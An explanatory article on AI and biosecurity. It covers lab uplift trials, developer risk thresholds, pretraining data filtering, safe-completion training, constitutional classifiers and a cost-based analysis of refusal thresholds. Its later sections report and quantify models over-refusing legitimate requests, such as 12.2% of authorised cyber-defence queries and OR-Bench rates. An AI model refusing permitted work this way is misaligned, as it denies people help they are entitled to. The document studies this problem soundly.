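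The participants may not have used the models as well as they could have either. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, which might have helped a model work out what had gone wrong. But those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use would not necessarily have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

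### Poor technique or poor advice

The obvious explanation for the trial's result is that novices lacked hands-on skill, which a chatbot cannot give them. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this for SecureBio and RAND by reading the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked closely at the cloning task, which begins with a problem solvable entirely on a computer.

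Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having asked for the right ones. Only 12 finished the task. Many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had a workable plan in their last attempt. The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implied. Fewer people had known what to do and failed at the bench than that count suggested.

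The other 31 people were trying something that could not have worked, and the models had often given incorrect advice. Hands-on skill still mattered, because 17 people with a workable plan did not finish, though some may have run out of time. We can't know how the 31 would have done with a better plan, but 41% is probably an optimistic estimate of how many had the skill to succeed.

A chatbot cannot give anyone manual skill, but its advice can improve. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held the trial's participants back. Nobody has yet shown that novices succeed more often when they follow the newer models' advice, but the finding makes the trial less reassuring about the models people use now.

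### Critics and developers

Ho and Berg describe two reasons people give for doubting that chatbots add much to the danger. The first is that laboratory work depends on knowledge that people gain through practice and cannot easily put into words. The second is that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed.

If the doubters are right, refusing explanations seems to add little safety. A novice with a 50% chance of success at each of a project's five stages has about a 3% chance of completing all five. An AI that made one stage certain would raise that to only about 6%. If she had no chance at one of the other stages, the AI would not improve her chance of completing the project.

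But one can exaggerate how much of a barrier hands-on skill is. More than half of the trial's internet group grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because biologists usually learn it from a mentor. Ho and Berg also thought the objection was somewhat overstated, and noted that many people already have access to a laboratory. Neither objection has much force for those people.

Developers increasingly worry about people who do have training. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 uses two thresholds, which also cover chemical weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1,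 though it says this is hard to establish with full confidence. It judges that the model has not reached CB-2, but calls this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It expects that Mythos 5 could speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success.

Its most striking evidence comes from an exercise in defending a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with a partner skilled at using AI. Three of the pairs included a specialist in plant disease, but two of the other three produced better plans than any of them. The pairs took 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

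If that result holds up, a trained biologist with a good model may not need a specialist in a neighbouring field. But there were only six pairs, and all of them had the model, so the exercise did not measure what the biologists would have achieved with the internet alone. The graders' estimate is a substitute for that comparison. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory either.

The card also reports contrary evidence from another exercise, in which five teams of three, each including a biologist with a doctorate, used the model to develop scenarios for a biological catastrophe. Experts found critical gaps in every plan. Reviewers found that the model invented citations and data, started from overly optimistic plans and recovered badly when someone pointed out its mistakes. A trained person is more likely to catch such errors, and Anthropic's chemistry testers found that users with more expertise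 got more out of the model. Hong and colleagues likewise suggest that their novices did poorly because a beginner may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Ho and Berg examined eight developers in 2025 and found no published information about biological risk tests from four of them. Anthropic reported the most but still left out important details. In a trial for Claude Opus 4, people using only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set its threshold at five times that score, or 125%, without saying whether scores could go above 100%. Developers also have a commercial reason to test or report too little, because a worrying result can force them to add restrictions. Ho and Berg nevertheless concluded that Anthropic had largely been right to tighten its protections in 2025, since the tests could not rule out the danger.

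The judgement has not changed much since June. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again places the model between the two thresholds, "with some uncertainty". Anthropic considers Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, to provide limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons. A refusal boundary that makes sense for one model can therefore be too strict for another.

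Critics and developers disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly have different users in mind. An explanation does little for a novice who lacks technique, and a trained virologist hardly needs one. But the virologist may lack a specialist who can check her plan or tell her why it failed, and a good model might do this. That strengthens the case for refusing to help plan or troubleshoot work with dangerous agents, but not for refusing textbook explanations.

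No laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) still relies on Hong and colleagues for its laboratory evidence. Their trial cost $1.9 million. METR considers that affordable and would like a new trial about every six months, but this one took a team of four more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running.

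In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would associate a fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That trial would still study novices. METR says studies of expert teams will be substantially harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure.

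## How refusal rules are learned from examples

Developers can write a one-sentence policy of explaining textbook biology while withholding help with dangerous laboratory work, but that sentence does not specify which messages fall into each category. They teach the distinction mostly through examples, which they can use when they choose the text a model learns from, when they train the model to respond to requests, and when they train the separate classifier that screens its conversations.

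Refusal rules are learned from many examples that a person or a program has labelled, usually as harmful or harmless. An automatic procedure finds patterns that predict the labels, and the developer relies on those patterns for unlabelled text.

### Removing dangerous text before training

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place, so some developers try to keep the model from acquiring it. They run a classifier over the pre-training text, discard the documents it marks as dangerous, and train the model on the rest. This filtering leaves a gap in the model's knowledge but doesn't teach it a rule about refusing.

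Several large developers had mentioned such filters by 2025 without giving details. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues described theirs in full in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several copies of a language model from scratch, some on unfiltered text and some on filtered text. The models were small by commercial standards and had no chatbot training, so the study measured only the models' knowledge.

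O'Brien and colleagues took their labels from the makers of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a quiz-like test of hazardous knowledge, who had collected 24,453 scientific papers close to dangerous work and 66,360 on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing from about 15,000 of the papers close to dangerous work. After some pruning, the blocklist had 6,178 terms. About 8% of the pre-training documents contained at least two of these terms and were counted as suspect.

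The strict version of the filter deleted every suspect document. The lenient version did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage, which covered about a tenth of the text, it sent suspect documents to a second classifier that evaluated their content. The team trained this classifier on roughly 198,000 labelled documents. Nearly all the expert labels were for scientific papers, so the team also used one language model to rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and another to label about 75,000 web pages.

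| Training text | Hazard test, multiple choice | Hazard test, no options shown | General exam in 57 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Lenient filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The filters removed 40% to 50% of the model's advantage over guessing on the multiple-choice questions, and nearly all of it on the harder version, where the model never sees the four options side by side. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

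These results are only limited evidence about how filtering affects harmless biology. O'Brien and colleagues report no observed loss of unrelated abilities, and they tested high-school and college biology separately. But they left virology out of that test because it overlapped too much with the hazard questions. Those questions are a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Each is harmless on its own, and some concern the modified viruses that gene therapists use to carry genes into cells. A filtered model's failure on such a question counts as a safety gain, even though it would make the model less useful to a gene therapist.

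In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They compared pairs of models trained on equal amounts of text. Filtering lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. The team calls this a 33% reduction because the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing, but the drop amounts to about three questions in a hundred. Scores on ordinary chemistry and biology questions did not drop significantly, which is better evidence about filtering's effect on harmless science than the other study offers. But the unfiltered model knew so little that the result may not apply to a model like Mythos 5, which outscores virologists on troubleshooting.

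A filter also needs a threshold to turn its classifier's score into a decision. O'Brien and colleagues' second classifier gave each document a score between 0 and 1, and they removed anything above 0.0105. This removed about 5% of the final-stage text, whereas a threshold of 0.5 would have removed about 2%. They chose to remove some harmless documents in order to miss few dangerous ones. Their samples of discarded text include a news report on oil prices during a Covid wave and an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. The blocklist alone was even less precise. In a test that included web pages, it caught 98% of the documents labeled dangerous, but 56% of the documents it flagged were labeled harmless.

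Such mistakes probably matter less in data filtering than in a chatbot's refusals, because a model that misses one article on oil prices can learn the same facts from another. The damage is greater when a filter removes most of what exists on a subject. Even then, the model can use information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a paper's abstract along with each question, and the models answered well. They add that a person who can find the abstract could read it without the model, so the uplift should be small. A company might use this ability to serve trusted users, by giving them access to a database of what the model never learned.

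It is harder to say how much filtering reduces uplift. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can learn from all kinds of text. If they are right, filtering should be least effective at stopping a model from helping with failed experiments, though neither team tested this. Advice on contaminated cultures and missing controls appears throughout harmless biology texts.

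In February 2026 more than 100 researchers endorsed a proposal to restrict some biological data at the source, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*. The proposal mainly concerns AI models that biologists train on DNA instead of text. It would leave most biological data open and restrict a narrow band, such as data that link a virus's genes to how easily it spreads. Legitimate researchers could still use these data, but nobody could download them anonymously. Restricting data at the source has an advantage over having each developer filter its own training data, because anyone can take a filtered model whose files are public and train it further on data that remain on the web. But Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data to restrict, so some developers guess and leave out viral data altogether.

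### Training the model to refuse or to say less

In post-training, the model is first trained on requests paired with approved responses, which makes its own responses more like the approved ones. Ordinary refusal training pairs harmless requests with full answers and harmful requests with short apologies. In a second stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, each response receives a score, or reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The model gradually learns which kinds of request lead to a refusal.

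In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) argue that refusal training is especially unsuited to dual-use subjects. They found that o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained this way, fully answered one request for a fireworks calculation but refused another that sought the same information in different words. In their view, refusal training teaches a model when to refuse instead of what makes an answer dangerous. Policy writers must then either block nearly all of a subject like virology or risk giving out dangerous detail.

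Safe-completion training grades the model's answer. It starts with a written specification of which answers are safe for each subject. A model receives a request and the specification, reasons about how the specification applies, and writes a response. A second model discards responses that break the rules. The developers then remove the specification from the remaining examples and train a new model on them, so it has to learn to apply the rules without seeing them. The new model learns to choose among a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests an alternative.

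In the reinforcement stage, one grading model scores how helpful a response is and another scores how safe it is, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose that someone asks how to plan a count of virus particles, the fourth of the bacteriophage questions, but about a virus that could start a pandemic. With invented scores, the possible responses might compare like this:

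| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete plan for the work | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A plan with some specifics left out | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| A general explanation of how such counts work | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| A refusal with a reason and an alternative | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

A model that can only comply or refuse has to choose between the first row and the last. Safe-completion training rewards the general explanation most. This suits a subject where more detail means more danger, because the model can answer the fourth question in no more detail than a textbook would. The developer also doesn't have to pick a point in the series where the model stops helping altogether.

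The developer has to decide how much detail is too much. OpenAI's policy prohibits "meaningful facilitation", meaning answers that would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. The policy includes troubleshooting in what should be assessed, which fits the evidence on uplift. But uplift depends on who reads the answer, and the grading model is given only the request and the response.

Multiplying the scores also allows a gain in helpfulness to outweigh a small loss of safety. If an extra detail raises helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers safety from 1 to 0.9, the reward rises from 0.50 to 0.54, and training will favour the detail. This may be acceptable, because OpenAI reserves the middle safety scores for borderline and minor violations. But whoever designs the grading model decides how much extra help justifies a slightly less safe answer.

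Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of which only looked dangerous. They trained two models that differed only in their safety training. The two were about equally safe, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained with safe-completions. Graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's policy-breaking answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so safety training may not explain all of that improvement.

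The half-point gain is less impressive than it looks, because the scale gives a bare refusal 1 and a response that offers only safety advice 2. A model that adds safety advice to its refusals will therefore score higher even if scientists learn nothing more from its answers. OpenAI also had people compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time, and rated the two similarly for safety. These reviewers had a good record on office-type tasks and used their own judgement of what was safe. Their ratings are useful for learning how the public sees the answers, but virologists would need to judge whether an answer about virology would help somebody build a weapon.

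For a professional, a general answer may be hardly better than a refusal. A vaccine researcher who asks why her cultures keep dying already knows how cell culture works. If the model responds with a general explanation, a count of refusals will not include her, so over-refusal can appear to fall while she gets no more help than before.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that makes refusals more informative, with explanations and constructive alternatives, without moving the refusal boundary. Wrongful refusals would be less annoying, but the model would still wrongly refuse the same requests.

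### Classifiers built from a written policy

A separate classifier needs its own examples, and developers can't easily collect thousands of real conversations about weapons, so Anthropic generates them. The method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of which kinds of content to block and which to allow. In the paper's chemical weapons example, acquiring restricted chemicals is listed as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless.

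The researchers ask a language model that has had no refusal training to write requests for every category, and then to write harmful and harmless answers. They also translate and rephrase the examples for variety. They add harmless conversations that contractors supplied, and train a smaller language model to tell harmful text from harmless text. Few of these examples need a human to label them, because a request is labeled "harmful" if the model wrote it for a category on the harmful list.

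The list of permitted content matters as much as the list of prohibited content. Sharma and colleagues call the permitted list essential for limiting over-refusal, since a classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry has no basis for treating school chemistry differently. Anthropic relied on the same idea when it rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier.

The classifier that reads the main model's answers produces a score that estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and updates it with each new word or piece of a word. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer there. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful answers but also more harmless ones, so the developer partly chooses the false-alarm rate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the threshold for several of their classifiers so that each would flag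 0.1% of a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

Anthropic's published rates of refused or flagged traffic have fallen considerably. An early prototype blocked far too much for public use. The improved 2025 version, which targeted chemical weapons, raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computation. In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran a new system on real traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of that traffic.

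Much of the saving in computation came from dividing the work between classifiers. In one version, a lightweight classifier screens every conversation and sends about 10% of them to a more accurate one. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because its flags only lead to a second check. The final system replaces it with an even simpler classifier, called a probe, that uses calculations the main model has already made while writing its answer. The researchers report that this system needs less than a fortieth as much computation as their baseline. That baseline needed about 50% more than the previous generation, so the saving over the older design is closer to 27-fold.

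A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.05% across all traffic has a negligible effect on most users, but it could still flag a large share of biologists' harmless questions, because few messages are about viruses. Suppose that a million messages include 2,000 about virology, and that all the false alarms are among those. The classifier wrongly flags 500 messages, which is 0.05% of the total but a quarter of those about virology. These numbers are invented, and the real proportion could be much higher or lower. To find out, a developer would have to measure the false-alarm rate among biologists.

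### Where labels come from, and when experts disagree

Expert labels are expensive. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. This is one reason developers ask a few experts to help define the danger and leave most of the labelling to language models. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the consulting firm Deloitte, SecureBio and a workshop of experts advised the company on how an attacker might use a model. The company then trained its classifiers to block the uses it considered most worrying.

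Generating the labels from one written policy makes them consistent, but not necessarily correct. If the policy puts the line between acceptable and refused requests in the wrong place, 100,000 examples generated from it will all share the mistake. A classifier can learn the misplaced line almost perfectly and get an excellent score on a test made from the same policy.

A classifier that does well on invented examples may do worse on real text, as Anthropic found when it filtered training data. Chen and colleagues first tested their classifiers on documents written by language models. A large model given the policy as an instruction did best, scoring 0.96 on a measure where 1 is perfect, while a small model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. On real documents, the small model's filter worked, but when they added the large model as a second check, the model trained on the filtered text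 had slightly more hazardous knowledge than one trained with no filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that the real documents differed too much from the invented ones, and that the definition of harm was too subtle to convey in an instruction. Anthropic also built a classifier for nuclear weapons content that flagged harmless conversations about current events, and concluded that real conversations are often ambiguous in ways that invented examples do not capture well.

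Better examples can fix some of this, but they cannot fix disagreement among experts. Eighteen biologists labeling the same request might split 12 to 6, as the US advisory board did over one of the H5N1 papers, with the majority judging the request safe to answer. The best a classifier trained on all 18 labels can do is score the request at one third, the share of biologists who considered it unsafe. Whether the system then answers or refuses, at least six of the experts will think it wrong. Asking 1,800 similar biologists would measure the split more precisely but would not remove it. Careless mistakes, by contrast, tend to cancel out as labels accumulate.

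This limit can be hard to see in a classifier's overall accuracy. Suppose experts agree unanimously on 900 of 1,000 requests and split two to one on the other 100. The best possible classifier would agree with a randomly chosen expert about 967 times, or 96.7% of the time. All the remaining disagreement concerns the 100 requests near the refusal boundary, which are the ones the developer most needed help with.

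In this simplified case, the score is the share of experts who object to an answer, so the threshold is the share who must object for the system to refuse. A third of the 18 biologists objected to answering the request that split them, so the system would answer it with a threshold of one half and refuse it with a threshold of one quarter. The lower threshold in effect lets a third of the experts veto the other two thirds. A cautious company might reasonably want that, given the harm a mistake could do, but the labels don't determine which threshold it should choose.

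Real training data usually don't show where experts disagree. In *Deep Ignorance* and in Anthropic's classifiers, each example is labeled either harmful or harmless. OpenAI's safety score can take values in between, but these represent how serious a violation is. A request still gets one score even when experts disagree about whether it is a violation at all. Whoever chooses the label or score settles the disagreement, perhaps without noticing it, and the trained system may then be confident about questions that biologists are unsure about.

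The choice of experts also affects the result. Wheeler (2025), in *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, notes that views on whether AI-enabled bioweapons are a credible threat vary widely between disciplines, including biotechnology, security, AI and the study of past weapons programmes. A developer that takes advice from security specialists may therefore get a different classifier from one that asks working biologists, even if both groups are competent and careful. The problem remains when a language model does the labelling. Yuan and colleagues used one to sort requests by the user's apparent intent. They acknowledge that such judgements are rather subjective and that theirs leaned towards caution, labelling some arguably dual-use requests as malicious.

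### Topics missing from the examples

No set of examples covers all of biology, and scientists keep adding to the field, so each method has to extrapolate beyond its examples. There are reasons to expect the methods to extrapolate differently, although the studies above were not designed to compare them.

The data filter is the hardest to correct. If its classifier misses a dangerous document, the model learns from it. The developer can improve the filter afterwards, but a model that has already learned the material would need retraining, which is very expensive for a large commercial model. A filter can also wrongly remove unfamiliar text. O'Brien and colleagues trained their second classifier only on English, and they suspect this is why it discarded some translation exercises, including one that mentioned drought monitoring.

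The main model is the most likely to handle an unfamiliar topic correctly. It has been trained on far more biology than any classifier's examples contain, and safe-completion training encourages it to consider how the rules apply before it answers. It can check whether an answer is a general explanation or a working plan even when the organism is unfamiliar. To find out how well this works, a developer would have to leave some topics out of the safety training and test the model on them.

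Filtering dangerous material out of training data could make refusal training less effective. Some researchers who filtered toxic language out of training text found that their models sometimes became easier to misuse, and suggested that a model may have to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that this applies to precise scientific knowledge. Still, a model that never learned virology may not recognise which virology questions are dangerous.

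A separate classifier probably extrapolates least well, because it is smaller and has learned a narrower task. Its score for a new topic depends on which training examples the topic resembles. Anthropic says its protection is weaker against approaches to weapons other than those it concentrated on, which it considers less likely. For the same reason, the classifier may mistake legitimate science, such as a new vaccine technique that is not on the permitted list, for the prohibited topic it most resembles.

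A classifier is the easiest of the three to change because the developer can leave the main model alone. The developer adds a category to the constitution, generates examples for it and retrains the classifier. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days of discovering a weakness. But a new category only helps if the developer can describe how the harmful requests in it differ from the harmless ones.

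## Why some requests cannot be separated by their text

Legitimate and malicious people sometimes type the same words, so a developer cannot describe how the harmful requests differ from the harmless ones. Training a classifier on more examples of that wording will not help it distinguish between the two groups. Learned refusal rules may still work in biology, because identical wording is only one of three obstacles, and the other two are easier to deal with.

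### Three obstacles

One obstacle is that requests become more dangerous gradually. Wherever a developer puts the refusal boundary, some nearly identical requests will fall on opposite sides of it. Its exact position is therefore somewhat arbitrary, but a boundary is still possible. A car is barely more dangerous at 51 kilometres an hour than at 50, but a speed limit of 50 is useful because a speedometer shows whether the car is above it. A classifier could likewise learn to distinguish requests to explain how biologists count a virus from requests to plan a count, since the two read differently.

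Overlap is harder to deal with, because when legitimate and malicious people send the same text, a rule based only on the text has to treat them alike. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, asks whether a chatbot should explain which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. The answer depends on who is asking and why, which can't be determined from the question. Overlap also occurs in everyday subjects. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) pairs each of its test questions with a harmless motive and a malicious one. For example, either a camper or an arsonist might ask how to light a fire without matches.

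Experts can agree that a request is ambiguous, so overlap is different from disagreement among experts. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three cybersecurity experts reviewed 300 requests and kept 150 that all three would classify the same way. They classified 50 of these as ambiguous because the information was dual-use or the text left out something important, such as whether a computer's owner had authorized the work. The researchers wanted three categories of equal size, so that number does not show how common ambiguous requests are.

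The remaining obstacle is poor training data. A classifier trained on too few examples, or on examples unlike real requests, will misclassify some requests that a careful reader would judge correctly. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes the error geometrically: training raises the probability of refusal inside the set of harmful requests, but the region of likely refusal can spread to nearby harmless requests.

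*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found probable errors of this kind in 2,390 conversations from an authorized cyber defense competition. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words associated with attacks, but only 11.2% of requests with the same meaning that lacked those words. Better training should be able to remove that difference, but this would lower the overall rate only to 11.2%, because the rates imply that only about 5% of the requests contained such words. The remaining refusals could also be learning errors, or they could reflect overlap, since attackers might send many of the same requests.

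According to *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025), some researchers attribute over-refusal in general to models reacting to keywords, while others argue that the refused requests are inherently ambiguous without more context. Both can be true of different requests. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it is also unclear why models refuse harmless requests even after training on correct labels.

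### The error floor

Let x be the text of a request, and r(x) the probability that someone who sends that text has a harmful purpose. If 100 people send the same text and three of them intend harm, r(x) is 3%. Answering all of them produces three errors, and refusing all of them produces 97. No rule based only on the text can produce fewer than three errors on average. Refusing a random half would produce an average of 50.

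Averaging the smaller error rate over all texts gives the lowest error rate that any text-only rule can reach:

error floor = sum over all x of P(x) × the smaller of r(x) and 1 − r(x)

Here P(x) is the share of requests with text x. Suppose 200 people send one request each, 100 with text A and 100 with text B. Ten of those who send A are malicious, as are 95 of those who send B. The best rule is to answer A and refuse B. Ten malicious people then get an answer, and five others are wrongly refused. The lowest possible error rate is therefore 15 in 200, or 7.5%.

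Statisticians call this floor the Bayes error. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) explains that it is zero only when the classes are completely separable. It is very low for handwritten digits, where one program misread only 0.21%, and higher for medical images, where even trained specialists can disagree. With enough examples, a suitable classifier approaches the floor, but no number of examples will get it lower.

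Leakage and over-refusal depend on the developer's policy, so they are not quite the same as the errors in this calculation. If the policy is to answer text A, a system that always answers it has no leakage or over-refusal, even though it helps ten malicious people. A system can therefore score perfectly on a test that compares its decisions with the policy, but that score provides no information about overlap.

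Estimating the floor for biology would be difficult. Ishida and colleagues have a simple method that averages people's estimates of how likely each item is to belong to each class. The calculation requires only those estimates, so a developer could share them without sharing any sensitive requests. But biologists who read a request can judge only how dangerous an answer would be, not how many of its senders mean harm, so their labels would mostly measure disagreement about the policy.

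### How much error better training can remove

Some models are clearly far above the floor. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models whose files anyone can download. One of their tests was OR-Bench, a large collection of harmless requests that look dangerous, with some harmful ones for comparison. Four of the models scored as follows:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests given an unsafe answer |
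|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen made fewer errors of both kinds than Llama or Airavata on the same requests, so overlap does not fully explain those two models' error rates. Across all 21 models, the two error rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032).

In *OR-Bench*, the paper that introduced the collection, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had found an apparently opposite pattern among 32 older models. Those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The two studies used different models and scored safety differently. Cui and colleagues counted refusals of harmful requests, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe answers, a measure on which a model could do well by responding safely without refusing.

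Neither correlation shows what happens when a developer makes one model stricter. Unless the model also gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, it will refuse more of both. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) found this trade-off when it varied the threshold of a filter called Jev. Plainly harmful requests almost never got an answer over a wide range of thresholds. The threshold mattered much more for harmful requests that were hard for Jev to classify.

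In *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) mapped each model's internal representations of requests and found that wrongly refused ones often lay near the border between harmless and harmful. They then developed a way to select requests near that border for testing and further training. This should help a model learn distinctions in the text that it has missed, but it cannot help when two people send the same text for different purposes, because the model's representation of both requests is the same.

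None of this gives a figure for biology. OR-Bench mostly covers subjects such as violence, hate and privacy. Cui and colleagues also used three language models to screen the requests meant to be harmless and kept only those that a majority judged safe, which probably removed many ambiguous ones. Tests like this can show that a model has learned badly, but they are a poor guide to how much harmful and harmless requests would overlap in use.

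### Weighing the two errors

The error floor also treats every error as equally bad, which makes it a poor guide when malicious users are rare. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) shows that the floor cannot exceed the share of the rarer class. If one biology question in 10,000 comes from a malicious person, a system that answers everything has an error rate of only 0.01%. Ling and Sheng (2008) note in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that always choosing the common class is often right if the only aim is to minimize the number of errors, but a developer worried about pandemics has other aims.

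Let B be the benefit lost when the system refuses a legitimate user, and H the harm avoided when it refuses a malicious one. The expected cost of refusing text x is (1 − r(x)) × B, and the expected cost of answering it is r(x) × H. Refusing is better when answering would cost more:

r(x) × H > (1 − r(x)) × B

Rearranging this gives the cost rule:

refuse when r(x) > B / (B + H)

| H compared with B | Refuse when r(x) exceeds |
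|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 100 times as large | about 1% |
| 10,000 times as large | about 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 times as large | about 0.0001% |

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that declines a large credit card payment even though it is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent payment would be a worse mistake. A safety margin can be rational for the same reason.

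H includes only the harm that the refusal prevents, so it depends on uplift. If a malicious person could get the same help from a library or another company's chatbot, H is close to zero and the threshold is close to 100%, so the system should answer. Elkan also lets the costs vary from case to case, since approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank more when the payment is larger. In biology, B and H both vary with the request. A textbook question and a request for help with a failed experiment could have the same r(x), but it might be right to answer one and refuse the other.

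### Rare harm and false alarms

Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 biology questions, 100 of them from people with a harmful purpose. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the real proportion. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of the legitimate ones would block 95 harmful requests and 19,998 legitimate ones, or about 210 legitimate requests for each harmful one. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.2% would lower that ratio to about 21 to 1.

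Answering the flagged requests would do 95 × H in harm, and refusing them loses 19,998 × B in benefit, so blocking them is worthwhile if H is more than about 210 times B. The filter also lets through five harmful requests along with about 980,000 legitimate ones. If H is more than about 196,000 times B, the harm from those five outweighs the benefit of answering the legitimate ones, and the system should refuse everything.

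| | 2% false alarms | 0.2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 95 | 95 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 19,998 | about 2,000 |
| Legitimate requests blocked per harmful one | about 210 | about 21 |
| Better to answer everything if H is below | 210 × B | 21 × B |
| Better to refuse everything if H is above | 196,000 × B | 200,000 × B |

A lower false-alarm rate spares most of the scientists and makes the filter worth using at a much lower H. It barely changes the H above which refusing everything is better, because that depends on the harmful requests the filter misses. If the filter caught 99 of the 100 harmful requests at the original false-alarm rate, that threshold would rise to about 980,000 × B. A developer who fears a catastrophe therefore gains more from catching the last few harmful requests, though ordinary users would notice fewer false alarms more.

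A classifier's score can also be misleading if its developer ignores how rare harmful requests are. Suppose the developer trains it on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and it gives a new request a 99% probability of being harmful. Elkan gives a formula for adjusting this probability when the proportions change, assuming that the requests within each class stay the same. If only one real request in 10,000 is harmful, the corrected probability is about 1%. If H is 50 times B, the threshold is about 2%, so the system should answer the request despite its 99% score.

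When harmful requests are rare, a filter's output can also make the filter seem more effective than it is. In one calculation by Cui and colleagues, their screening lets through 16% of harmful requests and 96% of harmless ones. Out of 100 harmful requests and 900 harmless ones, it would let through 880, of which 16, or 1.8%, are harmful. That share is low mainly because only 10% of the original requests were harmful.

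### When the possible harm is enormous

A pandemic could kill millions of people, but under the cost rule, H is large enough to justify refusing everything only if the chance of causing that harm is also large enough. Suppose that a legitimate user loses one hour of work to a refusal, and that an answer gives a malicious person an extra one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. The expected harm is one death. If the victim would otherwise have lived another 40 years, that is about 350,000 hours, so H is about 350,000 times B, and refusing everything should replace both versions of the filter.

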